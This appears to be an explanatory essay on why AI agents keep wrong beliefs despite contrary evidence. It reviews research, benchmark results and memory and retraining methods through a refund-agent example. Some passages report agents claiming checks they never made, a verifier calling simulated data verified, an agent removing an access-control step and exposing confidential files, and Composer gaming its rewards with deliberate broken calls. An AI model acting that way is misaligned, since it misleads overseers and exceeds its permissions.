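An agent's own choices can also stop evidence from arriving, even when the game is easy. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that orders stock. Its usual supplier delivers on time 80% of the time. A new supplier would do so 90% of the time, but the agent doesn't know this, and the first delivery is late. If the agent initially considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, it now estimates the new supplier's reliability at 33%. If it always chooses the supplier it considers best, it never orders from the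 new one again and never discovers its mistake. A late first delivery would lead it to reject one in ten such suppliers. At ten orders a week, the mistake would result in one extra late delivery a week on average.

The opposite mistake, overrating an option, tends to correct itself. An agent that overrates a supplier keeps ordering from it and sees the late deliveries. The refund agent overrates its approvals but doesn't correct the mistake, because it never sees what they cost.

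Economists call this kind of steady state, in which feedback always fits the agent's beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium. An agent can reach one even if it recognises the value of experiments. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a firm that does not know how demand depends on its price. According to the American Economic Association's *Michael Rothschild, Distinguished Fellow 2005*, Rothschild found that a firm that experiments optimally may still settle on the wrong price and never learn from the mistake.

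This can happen because the firm values future profits less than present ones. If it discounts by 1% per round, an extra 0.1 points in every future round is worth about 10 points now. If it also thinks there is a 2% chance that another price would bring this gain, finding out is worth 0.2 points. If the trials would cost 0.3 points, the firm does better on average by stopping, although it will sometimes be wrong forever. Customers can also make trials less useful. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds that when buyers may reject a price strategically, the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing.

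Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe a seller who keeps making sales but stops learning. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At price p, the chance of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9p, which makes the best price 0.78, or 0.8 − 0.3p, which makes it 1.33. Both curves give a 50% chance of a sale at a price of 1, so at that price neither a sale nor a refusal helps the seller tell which curve is correct.

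A seller that always maximises expected profit from the next customer charges exactly 1 when it gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, and its belief then stays there. If it starts by giving the second curve a probability of 50%, its belief always converges to two thirds when that curve is correct, and does so half the time when the first curve is correct. When this happens, the seller loses about 6% or 8% of its profit, depending on which curve is correct, for as long as it operates.

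These sellers could still learn the truth if they gathered enough evidence. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study agents that cannot, because the truth is not among the hypotheses they consider. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent acts in the best way given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only the hypotheses that come closest to the truth. KL divergence measures closeness, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it:

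K(θ) = Σ σ(x) × D(Q(·|x) ‖ Q_θ(·|x)), summed over actions x

Here σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, Q gives the true probabilities of the results, and Q_θ gives the probabilities under hypothesis θ. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if such agents' behaviour settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium. More data makes the agent more confident in the closest hypothesis, even though that hypothesis is false.

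In one of their examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The student's results are independent of one another, so the comments have no effect. But the student usually does better after an unusually bad performance and worse after an unusually good one. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance, the next is better by 0.8 standard deviations on average. An instructor who does not consider that these changes would happen anyway concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and becomes too critical.

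The refund agent could make a similar error in the earlier case, where the window is 14 days for electronics and 30 for clothes, if it considers only policies with a single window for all goods. Suppose 70% of requests between 15 and 30 days old concern electronics, and reviewers correctly report whether each refund was due. The agent assumes that reviewers are wrong one time in ten. Each report then favours 14 days over 30 by an average of 0.88 nats, so ten reports typically multiply the odds of a 14-day window by about 6,600. The agent becomes almost certain that the window is 14 days and wrongly refuses the 6 clothing requests among the 20 requests a day in that range.

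### What it costs to find out

An agent that deliberately tries an option that looks worse expects to lose something by it. The ordering agent estimates that each order from the rejected supplier adds 0.47 late deliveries on average, so placing one order in 50 there would add fewer than one late delivery per 100 orders. Some trials are too dangerous to make, but this one risks little, and after several on-time deliveries the agent would correct its belief.

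The trial must also be informative. Harrison and colleagues simulated a seller that charged a trial price whenever its belief came close to the point where learning stops. Over 2,000 customers, a trial price of 0.5 limited the total loss to the profit an informed seller would expect from about four customers. With a trial price of 1, which is uninformative, the loss equaled the expected profit from 144 customers. Avoiding prices within 0.2 of the uninformative one limited the loss to the expected profit from about seven customers. These low losses depend on the seller knowing that one of two curves is correct, and an agent with more possibilities would need more trials.

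An audit provides evidence about a rejected option without requiring the agent to choose it. For example, the retailer could ask another company for the new supplier's delivery records, or check a sample of refused refunds as well as approved ones. If an audit costs more than it saves on the decision it covers, the problem resembles the spam filter with an expensive "don't know". The number of audits in T decisions should then be of order T^(2/3), which is about 464 in 10,000 decisions (4.6%) and 10,000 in a million (1%). If the truth can change, the audits have to continue at a steady rate instead. Some options are impossible to audit. For example, nobody can observe whether a customer would have accepted an offer that the agent never made.

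The agent can also pass a request to a person before it acts, and pay for the answer. If a wrong refund decision costs $40 and a ruling costs $5, then c is 0.125, well below the threshold of 1/2, and asking is worthwhile whenever the agent's chance of being wrong exceeds one in eight. If a ruling cost more than $20, the agent would do better to guess even when both answers were equally likely, and would ask only to improve later decisions. An agent that is certain of the 30-day window would not ask at either price, so the retailer has to send some requests to a person regardless of the agent's confidence.

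None of these remedies is enough if the agent never considers the right hypothesis. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10 and underestimates how steeply demand falls as the price rises. In equilibrium, it charges 10 to one customer in 36. It believes that both prices earn about 67, but the low price actually earns 68 and the high price 20. The seller keeps trying both prices, but the results never correct its belief because none of the hypotheses it considers fits them.

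The agent therefore has to test whether its best hypothesis fits the evidence at all. If the refund agent believes in a 14-day window for all goods, it expects reviewers to report that a refund was due on 10% of the requests in the disputed range, but they report this on 30%, a divergence of 0.154 nats per request. If one false alarm per 10,000 of these requests is allowed, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 60 requests. Reviewers who check 20 random decisions a day see one such request a day, so the alarm would take about two months. If a reviewer instead wrote "clothes still have 30 days", the agent would have the missing hypothesis the same day.

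## Whether language-model agents act on contrary evidence

A reviewer's note about the return window helps only if the agent acts on it. If reviewers send the refund agent one note a day naming the broken rule, but the agent acts on only one note in ten, the correction takes ten days on average instead of one, and the agent makes 200 wrong refunds instead of 20. Doubling the number of reviews would cut the delay to five days. If the agent acted on every note, the delay would fall to one day without any extra reviews.

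Studies from 2026 differ widely on how often agents act on contrary evidence. In one, agents acted on it in about a tenth of the runs that contained any, while in another they corrected three quarters of their wrong conclusions. Much of the difference probably comes from which runs the researchers chose.

### Unused evidence in failed runs

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 59, a manager agent assembled a group of experts to answer a question. In another 29, an orchestrator directed agents that browsed the web, read files and wrote code. The other seven came from a mixed collection. Other researchers published all these runs in 2025, so the models are older than those of late 2026.

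A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated each run by reading it from beginning to end and filling in a form with 38 fields. It recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, and whether anything in the run had contradicted that fault before the failure. For each step it named, it had to cite the place in the log so that readers could check it.

In the 88 question-answering runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median delay before a fault showed in the output was 67% of the run's length. In 42% of the faults, the agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, it invented a fact or result, or claimed to have made a check that it hadn't.

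Contrary evidence was present in 68 of the 95 runs. The table shows what the agents did with it.

| Use of the contrary evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent received it, but none mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |

The form also had a category for evidence that no agent saw, and the one remaining run presumably belongs there. In one of the 19 runs where an agent acknowledged the evidence, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the fault entered.

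By this count, agents more often passed over evidence against the fault (60 runs) than received none (27 runs). Better feedback might still have helped in some of the 60, since a blunt correction is harder to overlook than a contradictory detail on a web page.

Noticing a problem did not lead to a full repair either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and in 14 more an agent voiced doubt that led to no follow-up. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another try. Four of these responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agents returned to the same loop in a different form.

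Claude marked 33 of the 95 runs for repeated steps. Repeating a call can make sense after a temporary fault, such as a timeout. But if a payment tool rejects a refund because the order number is missing a digit, the same call will fail again, and an agent that repeats it is ignoring evidence it received one step earlier.

An agent from a different collection spent most of its run acting on one unexamined belief. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory for its colleague Alex, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message to the wrong person changed anything outside the agent. The mistake was visible in two of its observations, but it never checked whether Alex had received the question and never restored the account's name.

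The counts depend on Claude's judgement, and an annotator who has read a run to its end can recognise contradictions that were much less obvious at the time. Wang and colleagues checked where Claude placed the origin of each fault against the step that human annotators had earlier marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 runs, and Claude's was earlier in most of the rest. This supports the finding that faults enter early, but no human checked the counts of unused evidence.

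A content filter also stopped the orchestrator in about 16 of the 29 runs that had one, and the surrounding program then submitted an answer that no agent had written. Some agents in those runs might have used the evidence if the runs had continued.

Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have reached 70 of the 95 faults. They did not rerun the agents with such a judge, so the number of failures it would have prevented is unknown.

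### Solutions in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents would find them, to measure how agents treat useful information they did not expect. The three benchmarks were Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) and AppWorld (everyday jobs such as managing emails and calendars). In the first two, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, described in the help text as returning the complete solution to the task.

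Each agent attempted each task ten times. A run counted as using the solution if the agent issued any command that referred to it, even just to read the file. The three models, all from 2025, were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on command-line tasks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
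| gpt-oss-120b | 81% saw it, 37% used it | 98% saw it, 17% used it | 98% saw it, 0.5% used it |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% saw it, 50% used it | 53% saw it, 6% used it | 100% saw it, 0.3% used it |
| Command A Reasoning | 80% saw it, 50% used it | 94% saw it, 15% used it | 91% saw it, 6% used it |

The agents failed many tasks whose answers they had seen. With the solution available, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

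The file's name had little effect on how often it was used. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b used a file named "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" in 7% of runs, compared with 8% for a plainer name in the same set-up.

Engländer and colleagues then checked whether the agents had suspected a trap. When an agent saw a solution but never used it, they had GLM-4.7 read the agent's reasoning over the next three turns. GLM-4.7 found no case of suspicion. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did not mention the solution in 50% of these runs, and mentioned it without any plan to look at it in another 45%. In about 5%, the agent said it preferred its own approach. On SWE-bench Verified, the reasoning did not mention the solution in 97% of these runs.

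Several changes raised the rate of use:

- More reasoning. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort, 28% at medium and 37% at high. Part of the increase came from seeing the file more often, but the rate among runs that saw it also rose, from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every level.
- Instructions to explore. With a basic prompt, the rate on Terminal-Bench was 23%. An instruction to investigate every file the agent found raised it to 37%. The same instruction also raised success on the original benchmark, without planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%.
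- Fewer tools. When gpt-oss-120b had a command line but no special file editor, it used the solution in 17% of SWE-bench runs, compared with 11% when it had both. The editor nonetheless raised the share of bugs it fixed.
- A prompt at the right moment. When a message asked the agent, on first seeing the file, whether anything it had observed might be relevant, the rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%.

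When the task told the agent to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs and succeeded in 82%. The agents could use the information, but often did not treat it as relevant unless prompted. Engländer and colleagues suspect the cause is training on examples in which tools return roughly what the agent was looking for. They tried three kinds of training meant to correct this, and none raised the rate.

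In ten attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once on 82.5% of tasks. If it had the same 37% chance of using it on every task, that figure would be 99%, so it must have passed over the solution repeatedly on some tasks. A refund agent that ignores one reviewer's note may likewise ignore the next if both have the same wording or format. The correction could then take longer than the ten days in the opening calculation.

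A planted solution offers an easier way to do the task, but it is not quite contrary evidence, because an agent that ignores it may still hold only true beliefs. Some agents may also have a good reason not to use it. The 2025 models rarely gave one, but a newer model might deliberately avoid the solution because it recognised that using it would be cheating. A low rate of use would then reveal little about how the model handles evidence.

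### Corrections in successful runs

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, found that agents playing ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games on coloured grids, corrected most of their mistaken beliefs. The player gets no instructions and has to work out from the results of its own actions what each control does and how to win. Later levels introduce new rules or combine old ones.

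Liu and colleagues asked people to think aloud while playing, and analysed 144 completed games from 64 players. For comparison, they collected public records of language-model agents playing the same 25 games. They analysed errors in 119 successful runs by agents with additional software for memory, planning or testing hypotheses. These agents used Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol, all more recent than the models in the planted-solution experiments.

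A wrong conclusion counted only if the player had accepted it (tentative guesses were excluded) and it conflicted with how the game worked. For instance, one player believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change. Clicking on the shape's white end was enough, and the player withdrew the explanation.

| | Wrong conclusions | Later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, 119 successful runs | 593 | 451 (76%) |
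| People, 144 successful games | 15 | 11 (73%) |

The two percentages are close, but with only 15 cases for people, their rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 89%. Agents state each rule explicitly in their notes and code, whereas people do not say everything they believe, even when asked to think aloud, so the difference in totals does not show that agents make 40 times as many mistakes.

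Agents and people also recovered from failed plans at similar rates. Agents recovered from 728 of 822 failed attempts to reach a goal (89%), and people from 916 of 1,002 (91%).

The agents won all 119 games even though they left 142 wrong conclusions without a visible correction, an average of more than one per game. Some of those conclusions may have been harmless, or the agents may have dropped them without writing it down. A good result is therefore weak evidence that an agent's beliefs are right.

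### Why neither study gives the general rate

Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, and the think-aloud figures come only from successes. An agent that acts on contrary evidence is more likely to succeed, so corrections are less common among failures than across all attempts, and more common among successes.

Suppose 1,000 runs each contain a mistaken belief and evidence against it. The agents act on the evidence in 500 runs, and 400 of those (80%) succeed. They ignore it in the other 500, and 100 of those (20%) succeed.

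| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the evidence | 400 | 100 |
| Ignored the evidence | 100 | 400 |

Suppose agents use evidence 20% of the time in failed runs, 80% of the time in successful runs, and 50% of the time overall. A researcher who studies only the failures or only the successes will get the overall rate wrong, even if they count correctly.

The study of failures was more selective, because Claude recorded a fault only if its consequences reached the end of the run, which excluded faults the agents repaired along the way. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the step people had marked as decisive. In most of these runs, the step people had marked was a real error that the agents had fixed. Selection may also explain why no response removed the faulty state, since a complete repair would often have made the run a success.

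The think-aloud analysis of people's games similarly leaves out unfinished games, in which players may have held on to wrong ideas for longer. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that members of the public completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the same 25 games.

Averaging the two studies' results would not give a general rate either, because the studies used different models and tasks and measured different things. The 7 in 68 is a share of runs with contrary evidence, while the 451 in 593 is a share of wrong conclusions, whether or not the agent met evidence against them.

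A better design would create the mistaken belief and control which agents receive contrary evidence. A retailer could start several hundred test copies of its refund agent with the 30-day window and give them all the same requests. After the tenth request, half would receive a reviewer's reversal of a day-20 refund, and the other half would receive nothing. The retailer would then measure the effect of the evidence by comparing how many agents in each half looked up the policy or refused the next day-20 request, including agents that later failed or crashed.

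The test also needs agents that start with the correct 14-day window and receive a mistaken correction. Otherwise an agent that believes every reviewer would get a perfect score, even though misleading feedback can leave an agent worse off than no feedback. With about 390 runs in each group, the test would distinguish agents that use the evidence 50% of the time from agents that use it 60% of the time in four out of five cases. The retailer could also vary the wording and timing of the reversal to find out what makes evidence easy to miss.

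Engländer and colleagues came close to this design, because they planted the information themselves and counted every run regardless of outcome. Repeating their experiments with evidence against something the agent already believed, instead of a solution, would supply most of what is missing.

### Whether newer models do better

The newest models are far better at learning the rules of unfamiliar games. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines action efficiency as the number of turns an agent needs to solve an environment on first contact. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares that number with the median among first-time human players who completed the level:

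level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If the median player needs 20 actions and an agent spends 20 extra actions testing a false theory, the agent scores 25% on that level. An agent that uses fewer actions than the median player can score at most 115%. Later levels count for more, so using a theory that works only on the first level adds little to the total score. Reasoning does not count as an action, so the score measures how much experience an agent needs before it acts on the right rules, however long it thinks about each observation.

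In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking moved its character instantly. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes, but the agent kept a version of its theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5 more often failed to settle on any theory. In one game it correctly described a mirror effect, but then went on to compare the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong without using what it had found.

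Scores then rose within months. The table combines figures from that analysis with figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scores of the three newest models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date of result | Standard set-up | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
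| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Much of the difference between the last two columns comes from what the agent keeps from earlier steps. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run that kept this reasoning and condensed long histories. The model then solved all six levels of a game where no leading model had passed the first level.

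GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, which let it carry forward notes of its choice. It scored 99.9% in a second set-up that also preserved its reasoning between requests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it still scored 96.7% in the second set-up with its reasoning effort set to none.

The games respond to actions in the same way in both set-ups, so the gap cannot be explained by how much evidence each action provides. An agent that has lost its reasons for a belief will find it harder to tell which new observations conflict with that belief. It can also lose correct beliefs. In the records that Liu and colleagues examined, GPT-6 Astra later drifted away from 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised in the standard set-up, compared with 4 of 132 when it kept its reasoning. The second figure is less certain because the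 model stated its beliefs explicitly less often in those records.

Some recent models have improved less. ARC Prize lists scores of 10.05% for Grok 4.7 in September, 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and 2.55% for Inkling 2 Small in November. A retailer that runs its refund agent on a smaller, cheaper model cannot assume that model learns from evidence as well as the leading models do.

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not show how an agent treats evidence it was not looking for. The player knows from the start that it has to discover the rules, and every action brings an immediate and accurate response, but the refund agent believes it already knows the rules, and a reversed refund arrives among hundreds of routine messages. This is closer to the planted-solution experiments, where 2025 models did poorly. Repeating those experiments with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would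 show how far the improvement carries over. In the meantime, the retailer could ask the agent with every reversal whether the decision still fits its understanding of the policy. A similar prompt raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the planted solutions by 16 percentage points.

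## Where a wrong belief is stored and how long it takes to fix

Once the retailer knows that its agent has the wrong return window, someone has to replace "30 days" wherever the agent keeps it. A correction in the context takes effect at the agent's next step but may not last beyond the current customer. If the correction goes into stored memory, it takes effect at the next task, unless the system waits for confirmation. Updating the weights takes hours at the fastest, and developers may go months between updates. The agent issues another 20 wrong refunds each day until the correction takes effect.

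### Context

An operator can correct the context in seconds by adding the right information or removing the wrong information, but the correction disappears when the task ends. If the refund agent starts each request with a new context, the retailer has to put "14 days" in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every context.

Removing a mistake from the agent's history does not undo the mistake's effects. If the agent has already paid a day-20 refund, deleting the payment from its history does not bring the money back. Software that shortens long histories may remove mistakes in this way automatically.

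In the first experiment of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026), agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up and saving a value for each square. The researchers froze 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value, then gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same grid with four different histories and let them continue for up to 24 steps. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that ended up correct.

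| History the model received | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| Unchanged, plus a note with no information | 51% |
| Unchanged, plus a note with the error and the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the right value | 44% |

The last two histories both contain the right value, but only the one with the note states that the grid is still wrong. Most of the note's benefit came at the square it named. The loss from rewriting is harder to explain, because about two thirds of it came at other squares. The note also appeared as a message from the user, which may have given it extra weight. In another experiment, the right value alone kept most of the benefit, while a note that identified the error without the right value had no clear effect.

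The second experiment used AppWorld and varied the state of the database as well as the agent's history. The researchers froze 65 tasks just after the agent had written to the database. They either kept or undid the change and, independently, showed the model a message saying that the step had succeeded or failed. The table gives the share of tasks that the two models then completed.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present |
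|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the message matched the database. In tasks where a step added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. A refund agent that did this would pay the customer twice. The pattern was statistically clear in six of the eight models tested. However, the failure message also included an explicit claim that no data had changed, which may explain part of the effect.

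Histories and databases also disagree without researchers causing it. Agents declared 1,074 of the original grid tasks finished, and in 393 of them (37%) the grid held a wrong value that the agent's history showed as saved. The retailer should therefore leave the mistaken approval in the history and add a note that the window is 14 days, that this refund was an error and that the customer still has the money.

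### Stored memory

Editing a stored note also takes seconds, but the new note may affect tasks that nobody had in mind. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), agents wrote themselves a lesson after each task. Many lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm on others. Broad lessons did the most harm, and narrowing them fixed many of them. For example, after one reversed refund, an agent might write "refuse refunds on older purchases" and start refusing valid requests on day 10.

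An agent can apply even a note from a harmless task too broadly. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a note that Claude Opus 4.7 saved after deleting a scratch file. With that note in memory, the agent later removed an access-control step without asking, which gave every reader on the account access to confidential case files. It acted unsafely in all ten runs with the note.

Agents that constantly rewrite their notes can lose correct beliefs too. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it write general lessons from the correct solutions. When it wrote the lessons in one pass, it still solved all 19. When it revised them after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds. On a longer series of puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. When it managed its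 own memory, its score peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than without memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records and rewriting them into lessons only when there is a reason to.

An operator who deletes a bad note may miss other notes derived from it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule shapes an agent's later runs, and how the agent then uses those runs to write a new rule with the same fault. To find these derived rules, the operator needs to know what evidence each one came from.

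### Beliefs as testable hypotheses

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built a memory that keeps this evidence. It writes each belief as a prediction:

condition + action → observable result

The refund agent's belief might read, "If a purchase is 15 to 30 days old and I approve the refund, a reviewer will uphold it." If a reviewer reverses the refund on a 20-day-old purchase, that contradicts the hypothesis. The system keeps a list of observations for and against each hypothesis, and it can add to the list but never rewrite it.

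Before each action, the agent predicts the result. A wrong prediction prompts one or more new hypotheses, which the agent tests in later tasks or deliberate experiments. In most of the reported experiments, a hypothesis could guide ordinary decisions only after it had held in at least two episodes and for at least two different sets of objects. The wrong prediction that prompted the hypothesis was not enough, and a success that the hypothesis itself had caused did not count as independent support.

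When a counterexample arrives, EvoBelief first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. For example, if reviewers reverse day-20 refunds on electronics but uphold them on clothes, the 30-day rule could survive for clothes. If a rule has too little support left, it loses its influence, but EvoBelief keeps its record so that new evidence can restore it. EvoBelief retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

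One test, in a small grid world called MiniGrid, resembles an unannounced policy change. An agent must unlock a door in each of 40 episodes, and after episode 20 a different key opens it. In one recorded series, the old rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, and the system discarded the evidence for it. The agent succeeded again in episode 24 while still experimenting, and confirmed the new rule in episode 26. If the refund agent received one informative review a day and followed the same timetable, it would drop the 30-day rule after two days and confirm a replacement after six.

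The next table compares EvoBelief with the same agent without learned rules. Neither had a separate memory of past actions and results.

| Benchmark | Model | Without learned rules | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 66.4% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | GPT-5.4 | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks) | GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 71.1% |
| MiniGrid (key changes silently) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 69.6% |

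The MiniGrid gap is so large because those tasks also required a step the model did not predict. In an easier version with the same change of key, the figures were 49% and 81%. On a fourth benchmark, EvoBelief inferred a hidden physical law and completed 17 of 24 reactor tasks, while three rival agents completed none.

Some of these gains shrink when agents can also look up past actions and results. On ALFWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, this lookup cut EvoBelief's lead over the agent without learned rules from 24 points to 11. With lookup, EvoBelief led WorldEvolver, which also updates its knowledge during use, by 4 to 10 points on the household and laboratory tasks, but only the largest of these differences was statistically clear.

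The value of waiting for confirmation is also uncertain. In a MiniGrid test, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes when it required confirmation and 68.3% when it didn't. The same action always has the same result in MiniGrid, so a second observation adds little. Confirmation should be more useful when reviewers make mistakes, but mistaken reviews can also produce false counterexamples. An early version of EvoBelief retired a correct rule about plant nutrients because plants also need a seed in the soil, and the agent could not see whether one was there. A reviewer with the old policy sheet could discredit a correct 14-day rule in the same way.

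### When to retire a memory

Many systems decide whether to keep a memory by counting its successes and failures. ExpeL, for example, starts a new memory at 2, adds 1 for each vote for it, subtracts 1 for each vote against it and deletes it at zero. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) treats such counters as change detectors and compares them with CUSUM, assuming one vote for each checked use.

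Suppose a memory used to be wrong 5% of the time and is now wrong 25% of the time. CUSUM's log ratios then give these weights:

failure: ln(0.25/0.05) = 1.61

success: ln(0.75/0.95) = −0.24

A failure should therefore count about seven times as much as a success. With equal votes, the outdated memory gains 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points per use on average, so it looks more trustworthy the longer it stays. The probability that an ExpeL-style counter never deletes it is at least

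1 − (0.25/0.75)² = 0.89

and its average detection delay is infinite. The refund agent would fare even worse if the retailer scored its 30-day note on every reviewed decision. Only 7% of those decisions are wrong, so the note would gain 0.86 points per review, and the chance that the counter never deleted it would exceed 99%.

Even a memory that is now wrong every time can stay in place for a long time if it was often right in the past. Suppose the retailer scores the note only on requests between 15 and 30 days old, and reviewers see one of these a day. After 100 correct decisions the counter stands at 102, so it takes another 102 days to reach zero. After 1,000 correct decisions it takes 1,002 days. Because the counter has no upper limit, the delay can be arbitrarily long.

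Capping the counter makes the delay finite, but detection is still slow when all votes have equal weight. In the example with error rates of 5% and 25%, a counter with weights of 7 and 1 detects the change in 41 uses on average, with one false retirement per 160,000 uses. A capped counter with equal votes takes 5.7 times as long.

Zhou and colleagues tested the rules on questions that require several facts from a database, and edited the facts during the test. Across the five language models, 156 stored answers became outdated. At the end, 50% of them were still in use with ExpeL-style counters, compared with 2% with the weighted rule. The average delay, counting at most 10,000 uses per memory, was 4,069 uses for the counters and 67 for the weighted rule.

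A notice that a fact has changed is faster than either. The recommended system discards every affected memory as soon as it receives one, then builds a replacement and tests it from scratch. The weighted detector catches changes that nobody announced. When half the notices were missing, the system gave 325 outdated answers per 10,000 questions without the detector and 28 with it.

Strict testing can lower overall accuracy when changes are small. On real changes to Wikidata between 1992 and 2016, the counters gave three times as many outdated answers as a version of the tested system that did not discard memories when notified of a change. But the counters were 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because they used stored answers more often and most of those were still right. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the method needs a reliable check of each answer. The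 retailer should connect its policy database to the agent's memory, so that a change to the refund window removes every note that depends on it.

### Weights

To correct a belief in the weights, developers collect examples or rewards, train the model, test it and deploy the new version. Methods such as SDPO can train on written corrections, but the new model still needs testing. This extra work may improve results only slightly. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. Keeping earlier attempts in the context raised its success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates with GRPO raised it to 51.6%. However, agents that relied on earlier attempts often failed to inspect the current task and check their work, and the weight updates partly corrected this. A refund agent that copies last week's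 approvals might likewise fail to look up today's policy.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described one of the fastest retraining cycles. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trained its coding model on live use. Daily Dose of DS dates the account to March 2026. Cursor collected billions of tokens of user interactions, converted users' responses into rewards, adjusted the weights and ran a set of tests before deployment. The cycle took about five hours, so the company could ship several versions a day. Cursor had earlier trained Tab, its model for suggesting the next edit, using data on which suggestions users accepted. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

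In a comparison on live users, edits from the retrained Composer 1.5 were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These modest gains came from rewards so noisy that each update needed a very large batch. A mistake that affects 20 refunds a day at one retailer would hardly be noticeable in such a batch.

Fast retraining also taught Composer to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

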